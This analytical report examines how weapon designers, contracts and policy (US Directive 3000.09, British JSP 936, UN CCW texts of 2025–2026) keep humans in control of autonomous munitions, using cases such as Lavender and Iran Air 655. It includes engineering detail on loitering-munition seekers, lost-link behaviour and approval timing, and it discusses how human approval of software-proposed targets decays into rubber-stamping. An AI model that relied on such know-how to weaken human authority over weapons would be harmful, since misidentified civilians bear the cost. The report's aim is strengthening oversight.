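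The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It therefore appears not to cover a Switchblade that its operator steers all the way to a tank, but it does cover the same munition with a lock-on function.

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and as War on the Rocks points out, it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It is more specific about the interface, which must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for instance by showing which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

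An engineer cannot test "readily understandable", so somebody has to replace the phrase with something measurable. The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "concrete, testable requirements", but it contains no figures. The right-hand column below lists invented requirements for a loitering munition with a lock-on function.

| What the directive requires | A requirement that an engineer could test |
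|---|---|
| Show who performs which action | Trained operators correctly name who must act next in at least 99 per cent of trials |
| Give transparent feedback on status | The display marks the picture as old when it is more than 0.5 seconds behind |
| Provide clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | One control switches lock-on off in every mode, and the display confirms it within a second |
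| Complete the attack within the intended time and area, or stop or get more input | The munition does not begin its dive outside the area or after the time that the operator entered |
| Use technology and data that relevant staff can audit | The log stores the software version and the time of every command |

Even a simple figure such as 99 per cent needs more detail before it can go into a contract. If operators make a mistake once in every 100 trials on average, a test of 100 trials will still show no mistakes about 37 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, the company needs 299 trials without a mistake, and the trials need to involve many different operators. If the contract gives only the percentage, the company and the ministry will probably argue about the number of trials.

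The directive also defines failure broadly. It covers any inability of the system to perform as intended, and the listed causes include human error and "faulty human-machine interaction". This is stricter than Saxon's "function as designed", because the Aegis console's contribution to the crew's mistake could count as a failure under the directive.

Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, which does not require the lowest possible risk. A manufacturer should ask the department to put the acceptable level in writing, because otherwise nobody will have decided it before the first unintended attack.

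### What the weapon may do when the link is lost

The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if the operator and weapon could no longer communicate (a lost link), the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such clause.

Much of the old rule still follows from other provisions. A munition designed to look for a new target after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so the department must treat it as an autonomous weapon. The directive also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, so designers have to plan for both.

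Suppose an operator locks a munition onto a tank and commands the attack, and jamming cuts the link eight seconds before impact. The directive does not forbid the munition from continuing, because the operator selected that tank. But if the tank disappears behind a building, and the tracker picks up another vehicle and the munition attacks it, the munition has engaged a target that nobody selected.

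A munition that cannot complete the attack within the intended time and area has to end it or obtain more input from the operator. Without a link, it has to end the attack. The directive does not specify how an aircraft carrying explosives should do this. It could, for example, fly to a point chosen before launch or dive into open ground. The specification has to define the action, since people may be near either place.

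Some "fire and forget" munitions present a different problem because their seeker locks on only after launch, to something within the area it then covers. The directive classes them as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that only selected targets will be in that area. Meeting this condition depends largely on the user, who needs data from the manufacturer. A tank moving at 10 metres a second can leave a circle with a radius of 300 metres in half a minute. If the munition takes a minute to arrive, the seeker may detect only a civilian lorry that was driving behind the tank. To set a safe time limit, a commander needs to know how large an area the seeker covers, which the manufacturer is best placed to measure.

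### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development starts and again before the weapon enters service. Two of the three are the same both times: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before the weapon enters service.

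Four groups of weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects, such as missiles;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again by striking objects;
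- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against objects.

The first exemption partly settles how to classify a munition delivered with its search mode switched off. If the department intends to use the search mode later, the munition needs senior approval. If the manufacturer left the mode in the software for another customer and the department has no plans for it, the munition may be exempt, and deleting the mode from the American version would remove the doubt.

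The directive also defines the "specific target group" that an operator may select. A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank, such as the T-72, is not.

If a weapon is exempt from senior approval, officials still have to document why. They should do this before formal development and again before fielding, and they will need the manufacturer's description of every mode. If a weapon has already passed senior review, a substantial change to its algorithms, intended targets or operating environment can make a new review necessary, so a software update might delay delivery.

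The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic urged the department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. A waiver does not cover the general policy on interfaces and testing, so it does not permit a manufacturer to deliver an untested display.

### The British approach

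The British defence ministry published its own rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, part of a series of internal rule books. Like the American directive, JSP 936 is policy, and it applies to manufacturers mainly through contracts.

The American directive applies to weapons according to what they do, whether or not they use AI, while JSP 936 applies to any system that uses AI, including software for logistics or office work. JSP 936 builds on five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Project teams must consider these principles throughout a system's life, and the ministry appoints senior officers to oversee responsible AI in its branches. Since 2022, British policy has also opposed systems that would work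 without "context-appropriate human involvement".

A manufacturer selling one munition to both countries would have to organise its evidence in two ways. American officials would want to know which modes can select targets and whether each needs senior approval, while British officials would want to know where the munition uses AI, what harm it could do and who is responsible for it. A simple tracker that follows a patch of contrast across an image would fall under the American directive, but might contain nothing that the British ministry regards as AI.

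### The UN draft on manufacture, design and deactivation

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without settling whether that instrument would be a treaty.

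The group's draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had several clauses of interest to manufacturers:

- **Manufacture and transfer.** States "shall refrain" from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures.
- **Deactivation.** States should ensure that someone can deactivate LAWS "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons have a mechanism to destroy, switch off or neutralise themselves.
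- **Design.** The prohibitions, requirements and measures in that part of the draft "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use of LAWS".
- **Interfaces.** States should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".

All these clauses address states or nobody in particular. They would affect a manufacturer through national law or a contract, and only for weapons that count as LAWS. They would not cover a munition that can attack only the tank its operator has picked.

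The deactivation clause sets no time limit for "timely", and the words "and/or" would allow a state to rely on a self-destruct timer without giving the operator any means of intervening. A timer set for 30 minutes would not protect a bus that drives into view after five. Anyone writing a specification based on this clause would need to state separately whether a person can stop the weapon and how quickly.

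On 3 September 2026, the day before the group finished, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised text without the manufacture clause. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he removed it because some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and replacing it with "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. He left the issue for possible future negotiations.

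The deletion removed an explicit statement that a state should not make or transfer a weapon that nobody could use lawfully. Austria and Brazil regretted this, though Brazil expected later work to resolve the issue. Armenia said it would have welcomed text on the risks of transfer and diversion. The deletion did not make any weapon lawful, and export law and the duty to ensure respect for IHL still apply.

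### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Clauses changed until the last day, so the December draft is not a reliable guide to the final wording. Early news reports are not reliable guides either, since AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) appeared before the text was public. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, and a contract that refers to the UN elements should cite that document.

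A late change to the description of LAWS affects manufacturers directly. The December draft described them as systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The new version, in paragraph 25, uses the words "is capable of". Hours before the adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood this version. According to the transcript published by the United Nations, those words apply to the whole description, and a system's purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

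On this reading, a munition with a working search mode belongs in the category even if its maker sells it for attacks on targets an operator chooses. The American exemption depends partly on intended use, so the same munition could be exempt from senior review in the United States and still fit the UN description. Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) defended paragraph 25 in a working paper, calling the July version "workable and principled" and warning against narrowing it.

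The chair also explained that people choose a "specific group of targets" only if they have determined the group themselves, for instance by identifying a particular formation. If they give the system a category and it decides which objects in that category to attack, the system is still a LAWS. This is consistent with the American directive.

The adopted elements have less legal force than their wording suggests. Turkey stated for the record that paragraphs using "must" only reflect obligations a state already has, and that the references to control and human judgement set no new standard and do not require constant direct control. It also said that nothing in the report affects legitimate industrial activity or requires anyone to share source code or training data. Turkey's statement does not bind other states, but a company could quote it in a dispute over access to its training data,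 so a ministry that wants the data would be wise to put a right of access in the contract.

In den Bosch later summarised the report for the committee preparing the November conference. The summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, includes a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Austria told the same committee that the outcome was well below its expectations, that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute.

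### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group had left the decision on its next steps to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama instead wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027.

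The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts instead have 2027 and 2028 to write an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting is finished whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The positions behind this compromise were far apart:

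| Party | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Preferred voluntary, non-binding norms |
| Russia | Existing IHL already covers these weapons; states should choose their own forms of human control |
| Turkey | The group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument |
| ICRC | Regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules |
| Group of seven states | Wanted a binding protocol under the Convention |

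The seven had considerable support. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count during the conference, though Jurist more cautiously describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Under the consensus rule, even a clear majority could not adopt a mandate that the United States and Russia opposed.

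IHL applies to every weapon, as Russia argues, but its rules on attacks are general. They do not specify how quickly a weapon should respond to an abort command or what a display should show. A new international instrument could set some of these details, but states could also set them in national rules, as the United States has partly done. A common text would have the advantage that a manufacturer could not lose an order to a competitor whose government requires less.

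For now, a manufacturer has no new international duty, but a munition designed in 2026 may still be in service long after 2028. Keeping the search function in a separate software module will make that function much easier to remove or restrict later.

### How a contract passes duties to suppliers

During the UN talks, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held an event on how armed forces buy AI. Its note, on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page, describes procurement as the phase when states specify requirements for human-machine interaction and when legal reviews take place. At this stage, a company can also still object that two requirements conflict or that one is impossible to meet.

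The main contractor seldom makes the whole weapon, so it passes some of its duties to suppliers through "flow-down" clauses, which repeat terms of the main contract in the suppliers' contracts. American defence contracts already do this with cybersecurity rules.

The main contractor has to divide a rule about human judgement into specific requirements for each supplier, because copying the rule's words into a contract is not enough. A radio supplier that promises to "comply with Directive 3000.09" still does not know how fast its radio must be. If the operator's picture may be at most 0.5 seconds old, the contractor could allow 0.15 seconds for the camera and encoder, 0.2 for the radio and 0.1 for the display, and keep 0.05 in reserve. Each supplier then has a figure it can meet and test. The main contractor remains responsible for the total, since no supplier can measure it alone.

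Suppliers must also pass information back to the operator. The firm that trained the recognition software may know that its training images included few vehicles under snow. The operator needs to know this too, and will find out only if every contract in between requires the supplier to disclose known limits. The contracts also need to require suppliers to announce changes, because a supplier that switches to a cheaper chip might otherwise delay the operator's picture without telling anybody.

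These are all contractual duties that one company owes to another company or to a ministry. Someone injured in a strike normally cannot enforce them, because that person is not a party to the contract.

### Whether a supplier may limit use

A supplier can also try to restrict what its customer does with the product. In principle, a contract can include such a limit, but enforcing it is harder. A company has little control over munitions once it has delivered them, whereas a company that provides software over a network may be able to refuse certain requests or end the service.

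In 2026 the US Defense Department and the American AI company Anthropic were in dispute over how the department could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic supplied the models under an agreement from July 2025 worth up to $200 million, but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts within 180 days.

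Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement on 26 February that he did not object to partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but said current AI models were not reliable enough for them and the company would not knowingly supply a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk. The company had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable.

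The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions.

The two sides therefore disagreed about who decides the limits, not about a particular weapon that the department had announced. The department held that the law and its own policy set the limits, and that a supplier able to veto an operation would be a military risk. Anthropic did not want to rely on those limits alone. Directive 3000.09 helps explain why, since it allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and the department can change the directive.

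On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk. The formal designation followed in early March. Hegseth had announced a ban on business between military contractors and the company, but Anthropic said the designation could lawfully affect only the use of Claude in work for the department. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures challenged in that court, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation made under another statute while it considered the case.

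These early rulings concerned the government's reaction and did not establish that a supplier has a right to impose limits on a ministry. A ministry that dislikes a supplier's terms can ordinarily choose another supplier.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department at the end of February. The part OpenAI published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The contract cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which may protect OpenAI if the department later relaxes the directive. The limit is still narrower than Anthropic's because the directive does not require a person to approve every target.

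There is a good case for treating limits based on a product's testing differently from limits based on its supplier's values. A supplier that has tested its software only for marking vehicles on a screen can state that the software is unsuitable for selecting targets without a person. The department's own AI principles support such a limit, since they call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. More testing could remove that limit but would not change a refusal based on the supplier's values, where a government has stronger grounds for saying that elected officials should decide. Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was mainly technical, though the company also wanted to decide for itself when the technology was ready.

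A manufacturer that builds such software into a munition has to deal with these limits before it signs a contract with the supplier or the ministry. Anthropic's terms might allow software that helps an operator study a target, but would not allow the same software in a search mode. If the manufacturer promises the ministry any lawful use, its supplier may refuse to support some of those uses. The contracts should also state what happens to weapons already in service if the supplier withdraws, since an operator whose munition suddenly loses its recognition software may have less information about the target.

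## The human attack command

The attack command is the human input without which the weapon may not engage a given target. If a contract requires a person to approve every attack, a manufacturer could comply by providing a single button. Whether pressing that button amounts to a decision depends on what the operator knows at that moment and whether they could realistically refuse. For example, an operator who approves an attack on an indistinct grey shape because the last 40 such shapes were tanks has issued the command but has hardly verified the target.

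### Six conditions for a valid command

No treaty lists the conditions for a valid attack command, so the six in the table are, as a set, a proposal. The duties to verify targets and limit civilian harm imply some of them, and the US directive's interface rules support others. The set binds a manufacturer only where a contract or national law adopts it.

| Condition | What a designer can build | What a reviewer can check |
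|---|---|---|
| The operator sees the particular target and its surroundings | A close view and a wide view, both showing the warhead's danger area | In trials, operators notice people and vehicles near the target |
| The operator knows what the weapon will do next | A label that names the action, such as "dive at this vehicle now" | Operators correctly predict the next action in every mode |
| The operator has time to refuse | An early request for approval, or another circuit while the operator decides | The time left at the highest speed and the longest link delay |
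| The operator holds the authority | Personal credentials and a record of who permitted the attack | The control rejects anyone without permission |
| The approval covers a stated target, area and period, then lapses | Limits stored in the munition itself | The munition refuses to attack once any limit has passed |
| Silence never counts as consent | A deliberate action for each approval, with nothing selected in advance | Without any input, the munition does not attack |

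The first condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose a munition's camera has a 10-degree field of view and produces a picture 640 pixels wide. At 2 kilometres the picture covers about 350 metres, so each pixel covers about 55 centimetres. A tank seven metres long fills 13 pixels, but a person standing next to it may be only one pixel wide. Zooming in to 2 degrees makes the person visible but narrows the picture to 70 metres, so the operator can't see a bus approaching from 100 metres away from the tank. The operator needs both views before deciding.

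Whether the operator knows what the weapon will do next depends partly on how the command is worded. "Approve" might mean "follow this vehicle", "dive now" or "dive when the vehicle stops", and its meaning may change with the weapon's mode.

How long an operator has to refuse an attack depends on when the munition sends its request for approval. A munition that flies at 50 metres a second and sends the request 600 metres from the target leaves 12 seconds. If the picture and the command are each delayed by half a second, and the munition needs three seconds to line up its dive, the operator has eight seconds to examine the target area. If trials show that operators need 25 seconds, the munition has to send the request at least 1,450 metres from the target. A loitering munition can also give the operator more time by flying another circuit, as long as its battery lasts.

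Credentials can establish who the operator is, but not whether that person is authorized to order this attack. A soldier may have permission to fly the munition while a commander elsewhere decides on strikes. The system can prompt the operator for that commander's name and record it, but it cannot verify that the commander had good reasons.

### When an approval should expire

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends controls on autonomous weapons that include limits on the type of target, the area and the duration of use. Similar limits suit the approval of a single attack by a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator might approve an attack on one tank, inside a circle with a 200-metre radius, for 60 seconds. If the tank drives out of the circle after 20 seconds, the approval ends then.

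The approval should also lapse if the tracker loses the target, even briefly. The operator should then have to identify the target again from a current picture.

The timer has to run inside the munition. If it ran only in the control station, jamming could leave an expired approval in force, because the station could no longer withdraw it. The munition should also not begin a dive it cannot finish before the approval expires. Otherwise the approval might lapse two seconds before impact, too late to divert the armed munition somewhere safe.

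A countdown that ends in an attack breaks the sixth condition. The operator may be silent because he agrees, or because his screen has frozen, his radio has failed or he is dead.

### Single strikes or groups, one person or two, action or veto

The treaties do not expressly require a separate approval for every strike. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a study for SIPRI, describe two readings of IHL. On the first, the law regulates effects, so armed forces may divide tasks between people and machines in any way that produces lawful results. On the second, people must make certain judgements themselves. Approving a group of targets is easier to defend on the first reading. On the second, the defence depends on whether the person has actually assessed each target in the group.

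Speed is the main argument for group approval. If an operator has three munitions and sees three tanks at a crossroads, approving the strikes one at a time may let two tanks escape after the first explosion. One command for all three is reasonable if the operator has marked and examined each tank and the munitions will strike almost together. If they strike one after another, the other crews may surrender or an ambulance may arrive after the first hit, so the remaining approvals should lapse and the operator should look again.

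*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that "meaningful human control" leads to micromanagement. It would give machines more freedom and have commanders set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, as many Western armies do with subordinates under "mission command". But it also finds that machines can only partly satisfy several principles of mission command. Unlike a lieutenant ordered to destroy the armour in a valley, a munition may not recognise that a crew is surrendering, and it has no legal duty to spare them. Mission command may be a good way to organise a mission, but each attack within it still needs an attack command.

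A second approver can catch mistakes but requires more time and staff. If each of two people misses one false target in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in a hundred. If the second person sees the same poor picture, or trusts the first person's judgement, the rate may stay close to one in ten. The second person therefore needs different information, such as video from another drone. A soldier who carries and launches a small munition alone may have nobody to ask. A two-person setting for such a weapon makes most sense as an option that commanders can require near towns.

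Approval by veto is fastest, and it keeps working when more threats arrive than a crew can handle. But it treats the operator's silence as consent and turns a semi-autonomous weapon into a supervised autonomous one. A munition that can circle above a tank rarely needs that speed.

### How approval becomes nominal

Even a well-designed approval step can become a formality. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes software that continually reassigns tasks as the condition of military units changes. How much each officer has to check depends on how much the software produces, rather than on the number of staff, so officers have the least time for checking when the fighting is fastest. They also approve more as the software becomes more reliable and approval becomes routine. Once they approve nearly everything, the software is in effect making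 the decisions.

The operator's incentives make this worse. If recognition software proposes 50 targets a day and correctly identifies 49 of them, an operator who spends five seconds on each proposal instead of a minute saves about 46 minutes a day and is still right 98 per cent of the time. The harm from the shortcut falls on the people in or near the wrongly identified target.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* advises armed forces to measure how often operators reject recommendations and to record why. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds approval time, the quality of sampled reviews, and tests with planted errors. In these tests, reviewers receive some wrong proposals, and the system blocks the action if they approve one.

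Rejection rates and approval times are ambiguous on their own. Few rejections may mean that the software is good, and an operator who approves within a second may have watched the target for ten minutes beforehand. Planting errors tests more directly whether operators catch mistakes. If they catch all of 50 planted errors, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 6 per cent of errors of that kind. For weapons, these tests belong in simulators and exercises, because in combat, if the safeguard against acting on a planted error failed, the weapon would fire at a target that the testers knew was false.

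The manufacturer can supply the training mode and log what the operator saw, how long they saw it, and what they did next. The armed forces decide how many proposals each operator must handle, so they share responsibility for whether the operator's approval is a real decision.

### Experiments on automation bias

Few experiments have tested soldiers for the automation bias that concerns Sharkey. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part in May 2025, with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians had attended university and were no older than 25.

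Each participant judged whether the aircraft in ten pictures were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most trials the participant then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. Some of the advice was wrong. To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's advice for themselves.

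The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of 516 trials, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent of 1,592. These percentages understate the risk, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI predicted rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

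Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that people undertrusted the AI more often than they overtrusted it, but this is doubtful. They write that they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets with five easier pictures each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 trials in total, almost the number analysed. The "rejections" therefore probably include many cadets who kept an answer that was already right.

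The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is encouraging, but they answered only ten questions in a voluntary survey for a little course credit. The experiment does not show how a tired operator would respond to a proposal after reviewing about 200 others that night. It also could not measure failures to act when the software gives no warning. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas many targeting displays show the software's label first.

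A weapon could usefully follow the same order, with the operator classifying the vehicle before seeing the software's label and getting a warning if the two differ. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the designs that best counter automation bias make people check the output independently. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6 per cent). A display that shows how well the software has performed in similar conditions might therefore help operators decide how far to trust it.

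Older research found some of the same problems. Horowitz and Kahn's original civilian study of 9,000 adults, published in 2024, found that people who knew a little about AI were especially prone to rely on it too much. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found more automation bias when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the recognition software may therefore make its operator less likely to notice the remaining mistakes.

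### The 20-second approvals reported from Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation into Lavender, a system that Israeli forces reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), a source describes spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male, and says staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". According to Fortune (2024), Lavender's list reportedly contained up to 37,000 people at one point, and intelligence staff knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate. Fortune added that the sources were anonymous and that it could not verify their accounts.

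If these figures were right, and one marked person in ten was not a militant, the list would have included about 3,700 people marked by mistake. Checking a target's sex would not have shown that the men among them were marked by mistake, however long the check took. What the reviewer checks therefore matters at least as much as how long the review takes.

Israel rejects this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), the IDF said that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It called its information systems "merely tools for analysts" and said that analysts have orders to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF calls Lavender "simply a database". The IDF also told the Guardian that it attacks only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

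Other assessments differ. Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect" and attribute the use of Lavender to the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which longer reviews might not fix. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that, if the reviews were hurried, the likely causes were automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tired analysts. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the records of individual approvals.

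Tools like Lavender advise people and cannot attack anything, so they are not weapons. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) treat decision-support tools separately from weapon systems and warn that criticism of one type of military AI may not apply to another. The reports are relevant to a munition only if its operator must also accept or reject targets that software proposes. In that case, a log of what each operator examined would give an army evidence against false accusations and would help investigators prove any that are true.

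### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain made the decision himself and turned the firing key. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) shows how a deliberate human command could rest on false information. Distances in the timeline are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres), and times are in UTC.

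| Time | Aircraft | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| 06:43 | Still on the ground | Opens fire on Iranian gunboats |
| 06:47 | Takes off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with military and civilian traffic | Detects the aircraft 47 miles away |
| 06:49–06:50 | About 40 miles away | Begins radio warnings; the crew identifies the aircraft as an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away | Captain tells regional command that he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away; command agrees but wants a warning first |
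| 06:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | Captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 15 miles away, at 11,000 feet and still climbing | Soon afterwards, a crew member reports that it is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Still climbing | Captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles away, near 13,000 feet | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles away, at 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

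The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time he was also fighting the gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that equipment fell over in the control room.

The fuller text of the inquiry is more precise than Saxon's account about what the crew could see. The captain and his main advisers shared the four large screens of the ship's Aegis combat system, which showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. Individual consoles did display the altitude as a number, and the recorded data show that the airliner was climbing throughout.

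The inquiry traced the mistaken identification partly to another design feature. Aegis could query an aircraft's transponder for an identification code, but the area it queried did not automatically follow the aircraft the operator had selected. For almost 90 seconds, the area remained near Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew away. The operator probably received a military code from an aircraft on the ground and attributed it to the airliner, which was sending a civilian code.

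The inquiry attributed the false reports of a descent mainly to the crew. The man who made the reports may have confused distance with altitude, or stress may have led him to fit the data to the attack he expected, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's air warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the read-out in front of him. Another post should have provided a second check, but the officer who held it was inexperienced. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

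Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, given the other signs of danger and the lack of time. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system.

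The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, that the captain had acted prudently given what he knew, and that nobody had been negligent. It still recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the transponder check follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also wanted the screens to show "ascending" or "descending". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary said the navy would modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. No one faced discipline, although relatives of the dead later sued the US government and companies involved in building Aegis.

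Kahn and colleagues use the incident as an example of people rejecting a correct machine, but the inquiry does not support their claim that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe explained that Aegis was never supposed to identify types of aircraft. It held an accurate altitude and a civilian transponder code, and the crew had to infer from these that the aircraft was civilian. Reliance on spoken reports that contradicted the data was more of a problem than too much or too little trust in automation.

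The captain met some of the six conditions, since he had the authority, acted deliberately and had already declined to fire once. But his view of the target was inaccurate, and he had little time to correct it. Regional command's agreement did not make up for this, because the command had no usable live data from the ship and could not check the report of an F-14.

American ships also had to label the airliner "unknown assumed enemy", because internal directives applied that label to every aircraft coming from Iran. Crist ordered his staff to correct this rule. The airliner's failure to answer the radio then seemed to confirm the threat, although the pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed. A designer can reduce this risk by displaying unidentified aircraft as "unknown" and placing evidence against an attack,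 such as a steady climb, next to the attack control.

### The cost of delay in air defence

A ship's captain could object that every additional check gives an attacker more time. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft struck another American ship in the Gulf, USS Stark, killing 37 sailors, and the inquiry listed the memory of that attack among the influences on the Vincennes captain. Flight 655 was approaching at a little over six nautical miles a minute. The captain first planned to fire at 20 miles and did not want to let the aircraft come much closer than 10, which left about 95 seconds. A 30-second approval step would have used almost a third of that time. Against a missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears 20 kilometres away, the crew has 67 seconds in total.

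But a check can be improved without slowing it down. Reading on a shared screen that an aircraft is "ascending" takes less time than listening to several people report its altitude. The crew of the Vincennes had several minutes of accurate data and still reached the wrong conclusion, which firing sooner would not have corrected. Mistakes in air defence can also kill the people it is meant to protect, as when American Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

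The objection is strongest for incoming missiles, where Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept supervision with an override. A defensive system could limit that mode to objects that fly like missiles, while requiring a deliberate command to attack aircraft that might have people on board. A crew that waits for confirmation may still lose its ship. The state should decide how much of that risk to accept, and it needs the manufacturer's measurements of how long each check takes and how many mistakes it prevents.

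Time can matter for a loitering munition too, if the tank below is firing at the operator's own troops. The urgency may justify a shorter look at an isolated tank in a field, but not letting the munition attack when the operator has not answered, because those troops may by then be next to the tank.

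## Monitoring automatic target selection and attack

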